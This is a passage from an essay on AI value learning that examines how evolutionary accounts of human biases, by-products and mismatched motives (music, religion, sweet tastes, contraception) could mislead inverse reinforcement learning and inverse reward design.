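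Error management theory explains mistakes that lean towards the cheaper side. Other mistakes save effort. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, start from a problem much like Armstrong and Mindermann's, that infinitely many mental mechanisms could produce any given behaviour. They narrow the field by asking which mechanism would make the best use of limited time and brainpower. As *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) explains, this means adding the cost of thinking to the agent's utility function. In symbols, the best strategy h* is

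h* = argmax_h (E[u|h] − E[cost of h])

Here E[u|h] is the expected utility of the results when the person uses strategy h, and the other term is the expected utility lost to the thinking that h requires.

The approach grew out of rational analysis, which the psychologist John Anderson developed in 1990. Rational analysis assumes that evolution and learning adapted the mind to its usual environment, and explains some biases by how that environment differs from the laboratory. Researchers have used it to explain the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of heads makes tails more likely. But it assumes as few mental limits as possible, so it can't explain mistakes caused by the limits it leaves out. Lieder and Griffiths add these limits by borrowing the idea of bounded optimality from computer science. A program is "bounded-optimal" if no other program that the same machine could run would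 do better.

Anchoring shows how such a strategy can produce a systematic error. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the commuter is estimating the length of an unfamiliar drive and starts from a figure somebody has just mentioned, which is 16 minutes too low. Each round of thought halves her error. She loses 1 unit of utility for each minute of error and 3 units for each round of thought. The first round gains her 8 units and the second gains her 4, but a third would gain her only 2, so she stops at an estimate 4 minutes too low. If the figure had been 16 minutes too high, she would have stopped 4 minutes too high. Boltzmann noise would scatter her estimates on both sides of the truth, whereas this error is always on the side she started from.

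If the penalty for thinking is known, this approach helps a value learner considerably. Each candidate reward function then determines its own planner, the strategy that would best serve it, which excludes both the indifferent planner and the planner that minimizes reward. If the penalty is unknown, the learner has the same problem as with the man and the lion. Doubling both the penalty for an error and the penalty for a round of thought would leave all of the commuter's estimates unchanged. Similarly, someone who orders their usual dish without reading the menu may care little about food or may find menus tiring.

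### Learning goals and limits together

Some recent methods try to infer an agent's preferences and its computational limits together. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) gives the example of an agent in a maze that prefers an orange star to a blue one. When the route to the orange star is harder to find, but not longer, the agent goes to the blue one. A Boltzmann model can't account for this switch, because its predictions depend on how good each option is, not on how hard that is to work out. An observer using the model might conclude that the agent's preferences had changed.

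Jacob and colleagues add a "budget", the number of steps the agent searches before it acts, and infer it together with the rewards. They use search methods that can stop at any point and give their best answer so far, so a single long search shows what an agent with any smaller budget would have done. They tested this on simulated agents that planned in the way the method assumed, looking 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead in a maze. The method predicted 44% of moves in new positions, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model. It recovered the budgets almost perfectly, so Jacob and colleagues attribute its remaining mistakes entirely to errors in the inferred rewards.

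People also look further ahead in some situations than in others. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) account for this in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*. Their method learns one reward function and four planners that differ in how far ahead they add up reward. It then estimates which mixture of the four best predicts what people do in each situation. They applied it to 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars in a driving game.

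| Method | Next actions predicted correctly, crossing | Next actions predicted correctly, overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| IRL with unlimited foresight | 55% | 63% |
| IRL with varying foresight | 65% | 72% |
| Copying behaviour, with no reward function | 69% | 79% |

The new planner greatly improved the predictions but changed the inferred goals little. The correlation between the rewards learned with limited and unlimited foresight was about 0.75 for crossing and 0.86 for overtaking. Repeated runs of the new method agreed with each other only slightly better, at about 0.80 and 0.87. The most accurate method, in the last row of the table, didn't infer any goals, which is another reason not to judge inferred goals by predictions.

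Both methods assume a particular kind of limit and estimate its size from present behaviour, without using evolutionary history. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) work on the reverse problem, recovering biases in the attention of simulated drivers whose goals are taken as known. They leave inferring goals and biases together to future work.

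### Optimal after the fact

A common criticism of models like these is that they can make any behaviour look optimal after the fact. A theorist who has already seen the behaviour can fit it by choosing a goal, an ancestral environment and the amount of mental effort each strategy takes. The assumptions about effort are enough on their own. If the person's actual strategy takes no effort and every other strategy takes a prohibitive amount, then the actual strategy is the best one available whatever the person wants. This model is a version of the indifferent planner, expressed in terms of mental effort.

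Psychologists had a similar dispute over Bayesian models, which explain people's judgements as optimal inferences from evidence. *Pinning down the theoretical commitments of Bayesian cognitive models* (Jones and Love, 2011) criticises "Bayesian Fundamentalism" as limited because it neglects psychological mechanisms, and distinguishes it from "Bayesian Enlightenment", which combines mechanisms with rational principles. *The imaginary fundamentalists*, by Chater, Goodman and colleagues, replies that this fundamentalism doesn't exist. It says that researchers in the field study algorithms and neural circuits, pay close attention to the structure of people's environments, and rigorously compare rival models. Thomas Griffiths, who co-wrote the reply, later developed resource-rational analysis with Lieder.

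The reply is a reasonable defence of a research programme, because a model that is tested against others can be rejected. Haselton and Buss also used error management theory to predict something psychologists didn't already know, that women underestimate men's commitment, and then found evidence for it. But an experimenter who tests whether people use a good strategy usually knows their goal, having told them what they will be paid for. A value learner doesn't know the goal, and comparing how well models predict behaviour can't distinguish between two that predict the same behaviour.

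The learner would have to measure the time and effort that thinking takes independently of the choices it is trying to explain. Kim, Jeong and colleagues suggest testing their estimates of foresight by putting people under time pressure. The man in the canteen could be given extra time instead. If he chose salad whenever he had ten quiet minutes to decide, his usual choice of cake would look like a mental shortcut. If he still chose cake, lack of time to think would be an unlikely explanation, but lack of self-control might still explain it.

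### Mistakes that pass for goals

The evolutionary account of biases is most convincing when one error was clearly worse than the other and the goal is hardly in doubt. Almost everyone wants to avoid being hit, bitten or poisoned, so a learner can safely treat an exaggerated sense of an approaching object's speed as part of the planner. Resource rationality similarly accounts for mistakes that more time or a simpler problem would remove, such as planning too few steps ahead. Social biases are harder to explain this way, because it is uncertain how much each error harmed our ancestors. Haselton and Nettle's calculation about commitment assumes that 40% of men are deserters, a figure they call arbitrary.

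The greatest danger is assuming that a person's anxiety is well calibrated because anxiety is useful in general. *Adaptive behavior can produce maladaptive anxiety due to individual differences in experience* reports that about 15% of people have an anxiety disorder at some point in their lives, and argues that adaptive behaviour can leave some people with harmful anxiety because their experiences differ. For instance, someone who had a bad experience in a crowd may then avoid crowds and never discover that most of them are safe. A learner that assumed this person was responding optimally would have to infer that he found crowds unbearable. It would then help him stay at home, when he might have wanted help going out.

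Armstrong and Mindermann's objection applies fully to men's overestimation of women's interest. If the theory is right, the bias exists because the extra attempts gave ancestral men more children. A learner that treated the bias as a good strategy for a man's own goals would have to suppose that he cares so much more about sexual opportunities than about embarrassment that dozens of rejections are worth it. The learner might then encourage him to keep trying. But he may have mistaken politeness for interest, and he would probably want to be told.

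## By-products that look like goals, and goals that are by-products

Explaining a bias as the solution to an ancestral problem assumes that selection favoured it. But the bias may be a by-product, like the redness of blood. A value learner that ignores this possibility could mistake a by-product for something a person wants, while one that relies too heavily on evolutionary history could dismiss something a person wants because it is a by-product.

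### Spandrels and stories

*The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (Gould and Lewontin, 1979) begins with St Mark's in Venice, where a dome rests on rounded arches. Where two of the arches meet at a right angle, they leave a tapering triangular space called a spandrel. Any dome on rounded arches has these spaces, whether or not anyone decorates them. In St Mark's, each of the four spandrels holds a mosaic of an evangelist, with a man below him pouring water from a pitcher into the narrowing corner. The pictures fit so well that a visitor might think the arches were built to hold them, when the spandrels are in fact a by-product of supporting the dome that way.

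Gould and Lewontin accused biologists of reasoning like this visitor. They said biologists would break an organism into separate traits, propose a use for each one, and propose another if the first proved wrong. Biologists could also be wrong about what counts as a separate trait. The human chin results from the interaction of two growing regions of the jaw, though it looks like a trait with its own purpose. Similarly, if the commuter dislikes bridges and enjoys quiet, she may have no separate liking for the river road.

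One of Gould and Lewontin's examples is a study of mountain bluebirds by David Barash, who put a stuffed male near the nests of two pairs while the real male was out foraging. He did this once before the female laid her eggs and twice afterwards, at ten-day intervals. The first time, the returning male was aggressive towards the model and, to a lesser extent, towards his mate. His aggression then fell each time. Barash concluded that males guard against rivals most when a rival could still father the chicks. Gould and Lewontin suggest that the male may have learned to recognize the model as a fake. Barash could have checked by showing the model to other males for the first time after the eggs had appeared.

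Another team repeated the experiment with eastern bluebirds. The males never attacked their mates after inspecting the model male. When the team put out a model female, a real female flew off with the model's head. The team conjectured that replacement mates were scarcer in this species, which would make both results consistent with evolutionary theory. Gould and Lewontin ask what good a theory is if no careful study can count against it. They objected that biologists accepted explanations because they were plausible, but they didn't deny the power of selection, which they considered the most important mechanism of evolution.

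### Other ways a trait can arise

Chance is one alternative to selection. In a finite population, some genetic variants become more common because their carriers happen to leave more offspring, which biologists call genetic drift. Drift also eliminates most useful mutations soon after they appear. A new mutation with an advantage of s has a probability of about 2s of becoming established, so one with an advantage of 1% would be lost about 98% of the time. Slightly harmful variants often take over when the population size multiplied by the strength of selection is about one or less, as it would be for a variant that lowered fitness by 0.1% in a population of 1,000. If selection on a motive was this weak, people might have it or lack it by chance.

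Selection for one trait can also change another. Russell Lande used breeding experiments on mice to show that selecting for body size alone changes brain size. The slope he found, 0.35, implies that a line of mice bred to twice the size would have brains about 27% larger. Development also limits what selection can do. Early errors in an embryo disrupt everything that follows, so the first stages of growth are very hard to change. Human bodies are imperfectly suited to standing upright because so much of the human body plan evolved for life on four legs.

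A good fit to the environment can arise without selection. Many corals and sponges suit the currents around them because the currents shape them as they grow, and genetically identical members of one colony take different forms in different spots. Gould and Lewontin add that people adapt through culture, by learning practices from each other. A value learner would have trouble predicting a motive with any of these origins, however accurate its model of the problems our ancestors faced.

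### Exaptation

By-products can later become useful. The skull bones of a young mammal have not yet fused, which helps its head through the birth canal. Charles Darwin pointed out that this can't be why the joints between the bones first evolved, because young birds and reptiles have them too and only need to escape from a broken egg. *Exaptation* (Gould and Vrba, 1982) introduced its title term for features that now raise fitness but that selection didn't build for their present role. An exaptation may have begun as an adaptation for something else or as a by-product with no use.

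Feathers may have changed roles several times. In the scenario Gould and Vrba discuss, feathers first kept animals warm, then larger feathers on the arms helped them catch insects, and feathers helped birds fly only later. Gould and Vrba wrote that finding a small, feathered, running dinosaur ancestral to birds would show that early feathers were exaptations for flight. Palaeontologists have since found many feathered dinosaurs that could not fly.

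Gould and Vrba extend the idea to the human brain. Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, thought that selection couldn't have produced the brain, because people in what he considered primitive societies had mental powers they didn't use. Darwin saw that an organ built for one set of tasks can do countless others. Gould and Vrba conclude that most of what the brain now does to help people survive is exaptation. Even if they are right about abilities, selection could still have shaped the motives for using them. Reading, for example, is too recent for selection to have shaped it, but someone may read out of a curiosity that selection favoured.

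Sterelny and Griffiths (1999), in *Sex and Death*, question why the first of many selection pressures should have special status. The concept of adaptation helps explain why traits exist today, which depends on more than how they first arose. Dennett similarly objects that every adaptation is an exaptation, because each developed from something that once had a different use or none. Buss, Haselton and colleagues (1998), in *Adaptations, Exaptations, and Spandrels*, grant that the distinction between adaptation and exaptation may be one of degree but think it worth keeping. For example, knowing that feathers once kept animals warm explains features that do nothing for flight. For a value learner, the objection means that whether selection favoured a motive may depend on the period considered.

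### Who has to prove what

Adaptationists already had a strict standard for evidence. In *The Scientific Study of Adaptation*, Williams argued in 1966 that biologists should call an effect a function only if they can show that design rather than chance produced it, and that a benefit alone isn't enough. The eye easily meets this standard because it has transparent lenses in front of a dark membrane at exactly the distance where an image forms. Williams admitted that biologists usually recognized design by intuition, and he expected them to need formal criteria soon.

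Buss and colleagues list the usual signs of design as complexity, economy, efficiency, reliability, precision and functionality. Calling a trait an adaptation means claiming that such a combination is very unlikely to have arisen by chance or as a by-product. This resembles Kosoy's score, which measures how few random policies would do as well. But Buss and colleagues also expect anyone who calls a trait a by-product to support that claim, normally by identifying the adaptation that produced it and explaining the link. The belly button meets this requirement because it is what remains of the umbilical cord.

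Mayr (1983), in *How to Carry Out the Adaptationist Program?*, argues that biologists should try to explain a trait by selection first, and tentatively attribute it to chance only when all such explanations have failed. His reason is that they can show that selection would favour a trait, but can probably never prove that it arose by chance. He says that moving to a new hypothesis when one fails is normal science, and that asking what things are for has led to major discoveries. For example, asking why veins have valves helped William Harvey discover the circulation of blood. But Mayr accepts much of the criticism of this approach. He agrees that chance affects every stage of selection, and that explaining an organism piece by piece leads to "ludicrous answers".

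Both rules are sensible for a biologist, who can revise a classification later, but they would be arbitrary as rules for deciding what to value. Suppose biologists thought there was a 40% chance that selection had favoured some motive. Under Williams's rule they would treat it as a by-product until someone proved otherwise, while under Mayr's they would keep looking for its function. A machine that served only selected motives would serve or ignore this one depending on the rule, however deeply the people who had it cared about it.

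Buss and colleagues also list 30 findings about people that came from thinking about adaptation and selection, and say they couldn't find one that came from thinking about exaptations or spandrels. This is good evidence that the first approach had been more useful to psychologists by 1998, but weak evidence about how common by-products are, because researchers who look for adaptations are more likely to find them.

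Their more useful point for value learning is that people, as well as natural selection, can put an old trait to a new use. People hold tennis racquets with hands that evolved long before tennis, and they took up the game perhaps because they wanted company, status or a better appearance. An activity can therefore be new and useless for reproductive fitness while the motives behind it are old.

### Four kinds of trait

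Whether selection favoured a trait for its effects is a separate question from whether the trait now works as a motive. The answers can combine in four ways.

| Did selection favour it for its effects? | Is it a motive now? | Example | Possible mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Hunger | Replacing the desire for food with a desire for descendants |
| Yes | No | Valves in the veins | Treating a well-designed body part as something the person aims for |
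| No | No | The redness of blood | Treating a reliable side effect as a goal |
| No | Yes | Perhaps the love of music | Discarding the motive as noise |

The redness of blood can look like a goal because the body reliably makes red blood for a lifetime and replaces what it loses. A machine that mistook this for a preference might refuse to give an injured man a colourless blood substitute, even if it carried oxygen just as well. Redness may have acquired a use in blushing, but Gould and Lewontin point out that this wouldn't explain why blood is red. It also wouldn't show whether the man cares what colour his blood is, which we could find out only by learning about him.

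The opposite mistake partly depends on what we mean by noise. Buss and colleagues use the word for random variation unconnected to any adaptation, like small bumps in the glass of a light bulb. They count the bulb's heat as a by-product because making light also produces heat. A love of music is not noise in their sense, nor is it like the random errors in a Boltzmann model, since it can influence someone's choices in the same direction for decades. A learner that left it out of the reward function would have to account for the behaviour in some other way, probably as a bias.

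### How three methods would treat them

Boltzmann IRL, a selection filter, and a scoring method based on Kosoy's formula would treat these traits differently. The selection filter allows only motives that selection favoured. It is a simplified example, but a learner that drew all its possible motives from problems our ancestors faced would work the same way.

Bayes' rule shows how the filter can exclude a real value:

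P(R|behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour|R) P(R)

The filter sets the prior, P(R), to zero for any reward function that includes an unselected motive, so the product is also zero, whatever the person does.

Boltzmann IRL has the opposite tendency. If several things always come together, a person's choices alone can't show which of them the person wants, so the learner may spread reward across all of them, including side effects and habits.

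### Music

Darwin thought that neither the enjoyment of music nor the ability to make it was of the least use in daily life, and he guessed that music had first evolved to charm the opposite sex. In *Music as a coevolved system for social bonding*, Savage, Loui and colleagues (2020) take as their null hypothesis Steven Pinker's view that music is a useless by-product of other evolved capacities and that selection never directly favoured musical ability. The main attraction of this view is its simplicity. If people were already sensitive to voices, patterns and rhythm, they might enjoy music without any further adaptation.

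Savage and colleagues argue that musicality, the biological capacity for music, evolved because it strengthened social bonds. Other primates bond by grooming, which takes too much time in groups larger than about 20, whereas music can involve many people at once. A steady beat, separate pitches and repeated patterns make sounds easier to predict, so people can coordinate their singing and dancing, and doing so feels rewarding. Savage and colleagues also cite the presence of music across human cultures.

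Music may have begun as an invention that improved social bonding, and selection may then have favoured people with more musical ability. Dairy farming had a similar effect in some European and African populations, where it favoured adults who could digest milk. If music did begin this way, the love of it could have started as a by-product and later become an adaptation.

*Origins of music in credible signaling* (Mehr, Krasnow and colleagues, 2021) proposes that music evolved to give others reliable information. A group that performs well together shows how strong its coalition is, and a parent who sings to a baby shows that the baby has the parent's attention. *Against unitary theories of music evolution* (Harrison and Seale, 2021), a commentary on both papers, agrees that bonding and signalling helped shape musicality, but argues that both papers dismiss by-product explanations too quickly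 and present their own theories as complete.

That seems the most reasonable position, because musicality has many parts. Selection may have favoured keeping time with others without favouring a taste for sad songs. Universality is also weaker evidence of adaptation than it looks, since people everywhere could share a by-product of the same brain. Even an evolved capacity may go unused. The Northern Aché of Paraguay have lost both singing to infants and dancing.

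Suppose the commuter sings in a choir on Thursdays and plays music whenever she drives alone. Boltzmann IRL might infer from her Thursdays that she values the singing, the cold hall, the black clothes and the coffee at the interval, because they always occur together. Her solitary drives would help to separate the music from the rest, since she plays it there without the other three. Without such evidence, the learner might try to provide her with a cold hall as well as music.

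The scoring method would notice her singing more than her listening. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "hear music" takes 12 bits to describe, and that one random policy in eight would hear as much music as she does in the car. The score is

2^(−12) / 2^(−3) = 2^(−9) = 1/512

If "sing in tune and in time" takes 20 bits, and only one random policy in 2^40 would sing as well as she does, her singing scores 2^20, or about a million. The difference comes from how hard each activity is, and she might give up the choir long before the car radio.

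The effect of the selection filter depends on which theory is right. If Pinker is right, it would remove her love of music. If Savage and colleagues are right, it would keep the motive, but a learner that confused the motive with its function might suggest that she join a sports team. If Mehr and colleagues are right, a learner that made the same mistake might try to find her an audience. Neither suggestion would help her much, because what she likes is singing along on an empty road.

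A learner could soften the filter by treating unselected motives as unlikely instead of impossible, since no amount of evidence can raise a probability of zero. Suppose it gave a love of music a probability of 1 in 1,000 and otherwise assumed that she wanted company. If a love of music made each solitary drive with music twice as likely as a wish for company did, ten drives would multiply the odds by 1,024 and make the two motives about equally probable.

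### Female orgasm

In 1979 the anthropologist Donald Symons proposed that women can have orgasms because they share a basic design with men, in whom selection favoured orgasm. Men have nipples for a similar reason. Gould later endorsed Symons's view, and the philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd became its best-known defender. The anatomy supports it. Gould and Vrba note that the penis and the clitoris are homologous, meaning they have a common origin.

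Critics of the by-product view have proposed several functions for female orgasm. One hypothesis is that it makes conception more likely by helping to transport sperm. In 1998, Buss and colleagues considered this hypothesis reasonable and testable but thought the evidence for it was weak. Another is that orgasm gives a woman information about a man's quality or his investment in her.

Defenders of the by-product view reply that many women rarely or never have orgasms from intercourse alone, which would be odd if orgasm had evolved to help them conceive. This is a good argument against the sperm hypothesis but a poor one against the idea that orgasm helps women choose partners, since a response that distinguished between men would have to vary. The shared anatomy explains how women could have acquired the capacity for orgasm without selection for it, but selection might have modified that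 capacity afterwards.

Researchers could test the sperm hypothesis by comparing how often women who have orgasms and women who don't conceive, after controlling for differences such as age. Finding no difference would be evidence against the hypothesis. To support the by-product view, researchers would still need to rule out other functions and show how the development of men's capacity for orgasm also produces women's.

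The dispute matters to biologists, but it should have little influence on how a machine infers what a woman wants. Suppose she often has sex without an orgasm, sometimes mainly to please her partner. Boltzmann IRL would tend to assign reward to everything that regularly happens, including what she merely tolerates. The scoring method would probably underrate her wish for an orgasm, as it underrated the canteen man's wish for salad, because many random policies would satisfy that wish as well as her actual behavior does. If she used contraception carefully, the method might rank avoiding pregnancy as her main goal.

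Under the selection filter, whether a woman's pleasure counts as one of her goals would depend on the latest research. If biologists concluded from a fertility study that orgasm was a by-product, the machine would remove it from her goals, although nothing about her had changed. If the sperm hypothesis were true, the machine would count orgasm as a selected motive, but might still treat it as pointless for a woman who didn't want children or was past having them.

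### Religious belief

Gould suggested that religion, like reading, writing and the fine arts, is a by-product of a large brain. Buss and colleagues reply that this is too vague to test. They want to know which earlier traits produced religion, whether natural selection or human motives put those traits to a new use, and how religion then helped people survive or reproduce, if it did.

A by-product account of belief in unseen beings could start from the tendency to over-detect threats that error management theory predicts. People who often mistake the wind for an animal or a person might come to believe in beings they can't see, even though selection favoured only the caution. This links belief to an earlier trait, but it doesn't yet explain why people worship some unseen beings and forget others.

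Shared rituals hold groups together, and an adaptive account of religion might start there, but this social benefit doesn't show that selection favoured religious belief. People learn their religion from others, so both useful and harmful practices can spread without any genetic change.

Gould and Lewontin's discussion of Aztec human sacrifice shows how easily an adaptive story can go wrong. People often ate the victims' limbs, and the anthropologist Michael Harner proposed that the Aztecs practised sacrifice because they were short of meat. The biologist E. O. Wilson then used this as an example of an inherited tendency to eat meat. But only people of high status ate the victims, and they had enough food. Many experts also doubted that protein was scarce.

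Marshall Sahlins, another anthropologist, argued that sacrifice expressed the Aztecs' view of the cosmos and helped to maintain social ranks and tribute between cities. Each new ruler had to outdo the last, which stretched resources to their limit. The example is strong evidence against Harner's explanation, but one practice in one society can't settle whether a general tendency towards religious belief is a by-product.

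Suppose a woman eats nothing between dawn and dusk for a month each year because she believes God requires it. A simple form of Boltzmann IRL, with no feature for religious duty, might infer that she likes being hungry during the day. That reward would predict her behaviour that month fairly well, but an assistant that acted on it for the rest of the year would try to keep her from eating lunch.

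The scoring method would do better with the fast, since very few random policies would refuse food every day for a month and eat every night. It would have more trouble if she prayed for rain. In a scientist's model of the weather, her prayers would be no more effective than a random policy, so the method wouldn't identify rain as her goal. It could do so only by evaluating her actions under her own beliefs, which it would also have to infer.

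The selection filter, which keeps only values that evolution selected for, would discard a woman's religious devotion if religion is a by-product. If religious belief evolved because it strengthened groups, the filter would keep her devotion. But a learner that served this function instead of her motive might offer her a walking club with the same number of friends, which wouldn't help her obey God, the reason she fasts.

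## Motives fitted to past environments

Almost nobody doubts that selection favoured a taste for sweet things, so a selection filter would keep it. But that doesn't tell us what a woman wants when she reaches for a can of soda. Selection could favour a motive only for its effects in the conditions our ancestors lived in, and a mismatch arises when those conditions change but the motive doesn't.

Most motives respond to cues, such as a taste or a smell, that used to go with something useful. People can make a cue much stronger than it ever was in nature, as confectioners do with sweetness. The useful thing can also disappear while the cue remains, as has happened to young penguins off southern Africa.

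### Supernormal stimuli

The ethologist Nikolaas Tinbergen found that some birds would rather sit on a giant, bright blue plaster egg than on their own. Biologists call such an egg a supernormal stimulus, an exaggerated version of a natural cue that provokes a stronger response than the original.

Selection can easily produce a preference like this. Suppose larger eggs tend to hold healthier chicks, and no wild bird ever meets an egg too large to hatch. A bird that prefers the largest egg then does as well as one that prefers the largest egg below some sensible limit, so selection doesn't favour the limit. *Structural manipulations of a shelter resource reveal underlying preference functions* suggests a looser condition, that animals gain more by favouring slightly exaggerated things than they lose by sometimes choosing something too extreme. In its experiment, fish that shelter in empty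 snail shells chose among printed replicas, and most often preferred the most exaggerated ones, which were three standard deviations beyond the average. Shells like that are rare in nature but possible, so the experiment doesn't show whether the fish have a limit further out.

Past fitness constrains a motive only within the range of conditions that ancestors encountered. A value learner therefore can't use past fitness to predict how strongly someone will want a drink sweeter than any fruit.

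Exaggerated cues don't always produce a stronger response. *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* describes an experiment with barn swallows, which common cuckoos seldom use as hosts. The researchers expected recordings of begging cuckoo chicks to make the parents bring more food, but the parents didn't, and the males brought less. *An Attempt to Explain Visual Aesthetic Appreciation* gives chocolate as a human example of a supernormal stimulus, because manufacturers adjust the sugar and fat for maximum effect. That is plausible, but the swallow experiment shows why such a claim needs to be tested.

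### Penguins in an ecological trap

An ecological trap occurs when the environment changes and animals come to choose habitats where their fitness is lower than it would be elsewhere. Mayflies, for example, lay eggs on dry roads because asphalt reflects polarized light much as water does, as Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics (1998) found in *Why do mayflies lay their eggs en masse on dry asphalt roads?*

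In *Metapopulation Tracking Juvenile Penguins Reveals an Ecosystem-wide Ecological Trap*, Sherley, Ludynia and colleagues (2017) fitted satellite transmitters to 54 young African penguins from eight colonies that together hold about 87% of the species. The penguins crossed thousands of square kilometres of sea to reach cold water rich in chlorophyll, a sign of plankton. Sardines and anchovies used to be found where there was plankton. The plankton still grows off Namibia and western South Africa and still attracts the penguins, but fishing and climate change have removed most of the fish.

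In the Western Cape, survival among young penguins averaged about 50% before 2001 and 19% afterwards. Sherley and colleagues ran a population model with each figure. The model predicted 2,531 breeding pairs in 2015 with the lower figure, close to what observers counted, and 5,026 with the higher one. This comparison attributes the entire fall in survival to the trap, which may overstate its effect, and the population shrank in both versions because adults were also dying. But the evidence that the trap exists is strong, since the penguins swam about four times as fast as the currents and so can't simply have drifted to the wrong place.

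An observer using inverse reinforcement learning might conclude that these penguins want cold, green water. That is probably wrong, because a penguin that reaches the water and finds no fish is still hungry. Its motive is still useful, and the fault is in the planner, which determines how it searches. By contrast, a woman who drinks a soda gets the sweetness she expected and may be quite satisfied, so the mismatch could lie in the motive itself.

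### Berries, roots, soda and lentils

A small example with invented numbers shows why ancestral choices can't settle this.

| Food | When people could choose it | Sweetness | Nourishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berries | Ancestral | 3 | 3 |
| Roots | Ancestral | 1 | 1 |
| Soda | Modern | 5 | 0 |
| Lentils | Modern | 0 | 4 |

Suppose one ancestor wanted only sweetness and another only nourishment, and both valued berries two units more than roots. Under a Boltzmann model with β = 1, each would choose berries 88% of the time. They would have the same diet and leave the same number of descendants, so selection couldn't favour one motive over the other.

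Their descendants would behave very differently in a shop. The one who wants sweetness would choose soda over lentils more than 99% of the time, and the one who wants nourishment would do so less than 2% of the time. If an observer thought the two motives equally likely and assumed that shoppers know what they are buying, seeing a shopper choose soda once would make the sweetness motive about 55 times as likely as the nourishment motive.

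Now suppose the observer assumes that the woman wants nourishment, because the taste evolved to secure it. She picks soda 90 times out of 100. The Boltzmann model would need a β of about −0.55 to fit those choices, meaning that she tends to choose the less nourishing option. If the observer rules out negative values, the best fit is zero, and the model describes her choices as random.

The observer could keep the assumption by changing the planner. Perhaps the woman judges nourishment by taste, and so treats soda as if it had five units of it and lentils as if they had none. This account and a simple wish for sweetness predict her choices equally well, but a machine would bring her lentils under the first and soda under the second. If she wants nourishment, she gets four fewer units of it from soda than from lentils. If she wants sweetness, she gets five fewer units of it from lentils than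 from soda.

She may also want both, giving weight w to sweetness and 1 − w to nourishment. Berries are then worth 3 and roots 1 whatever w is, so the ancestral choices fit every value of w. In the shop, soda is worth 5w and lentils 4(1 − w), so she chooses soda if w is more than 4/9.

### Inverse reward design

Engineers have a similar problem when a robot meets something its designer never considered. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) imagine an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it on maps with only those kinds of ground. Her reward function has no sensible value for lava, so when the robot meets some, it drives straight in.

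Their remedy is to have the robot treat the reward function as evidence about what Alice wants. It is good evidence only about the situations she designed it for. They assume that Alice is more likely to write a particular reward function the better the resulting behaviour would serve her true goal there:

P(r̃|r\*, M) ∝ exp(βV)

Here r\* is the true reward function, r̃ is the one Alice wrote, and M is the environment she wrote it for. V is the true reward she could expect if a robot followed r̃ in M. β now measures how good a designer she is. Bayes' rule turns this around to estimate the true reward function from the written one:

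P(r\*|r̃, M) ∝ exp(βV) P(r\*) / Z(r\*)

Z(r\*) is the sum of exp(βV) over all the reward functions Alice could have written. Computing it is slow because the robot has to work out what it would do under each one, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tried a shortcut. The robot works out how it would behave in M under the written reward function, then runs inverse reinforcement learning as if it had observed β demonstrations of that behaviour.

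In the lava example, Alice's maps have no lava, so a reward function that penalizes lava and one that ignores it lead to the same behaviour on them, and the robot can't tell which one she meant. If it also plans cautiously, by choosing the path with the best worst case, it goes around the lava. In simulations where 5% of the test map was lava, robots that reasoned this way entered it less often than robots that took their reward function literally. This held even in a harder version where the robot had no lava detector and received only 50 raw measurements of each square.

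Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this caution would also make the robot avoid a giant pot of gold if Alice had never mentioned one. The method also relies on a simple model of her errors and needs the candidates to include the true reward function or something close to it.

The food example works the same way. Suppose Alice built a robot to gather food, tested it on berries and roots, and told it to collect sweetness. V is the same for every w, because each of those foods is exactly as nourishing as it is sweet. The evidence therefore cancels out of the formula, and the robot learns nothing about w from what Alice wrote. In a shop, soda could be worth anything from 0 to 5 to her, and lentils anything from 0 to 4. If the shop also sold berries, a cautious robot would buy those, since they are worth 3 whatever she meant.

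### Selection in place of Alice

It is tempting to apply this formula to people, with natural selection as the designer.

| In inverse reward design | With selection as the designer |
|---|---|
| The reward function Alice wrote | An inherited motive |
| The maps she tested it on | The ancestral environment |
| Lava | Soda |
| What Alice wants | Fitness |

The difference in the last row affects how useful the answer is. Alice both designs the robot and is the person it serves, so the robot needs to find out what she meant. Selection had no intentions, and the machine is supposed to serve the woman with the soda. Using the formula, it would learn how uncertain to be about whether soda raises fitness. She may not care about that, and she has little doubt about whether she likes soda.

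Selection gives people motives other than reproduction partly because they have limited knowledge, so a motive can depart from fitness even in the environment that shaped it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast inverse reward design, in which the designer makes mistakes, with the problem Singh and colleagues studied, in which the designer picks the best possible reward function for a limited learner. Evolution involves both problems, because human ancestors had limited minds and selection leaves by-products and flaws. Anyone who used the formula on an evolved motive would have to model both.

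Later versions of the method help Alice more than they would help an evolutionary biologist. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), the machine proposes new environments that should separate the remaining candidates and sees what reward function the designer writes for each. It could show Alice a map with lava, but nobody can expose a human population to supermarkets and wait to see what motives selection produces. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) combines reward functions that a designer wrote separately for several environments. It assumes that each reward function depends only on the true goal and its own environment. Human populations have lived in deserts, forests and the Arctic, but their motives don't meet this assumption because they inherited most of them from the same ancestors.

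### Smaller families

The difference between fitness and what people want is clearest with contraception. Suppose a couple have two children and then use contraception for fifteen years. If fitness is the objective, they seem to have been making a mistake that whole time. A biologist might reply that two well-supported children could eventually leave more descendants than six poor ones.

Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) tested that reply with Swedish records in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*. They studied 13,672 people born at a hospital in Uppsala between 1915 and 1929, and used national registers to trace their descendants up to 2009. This group's parents had 3.2 children on average. The group itself had 1.7, or 2.3 among those who had any.

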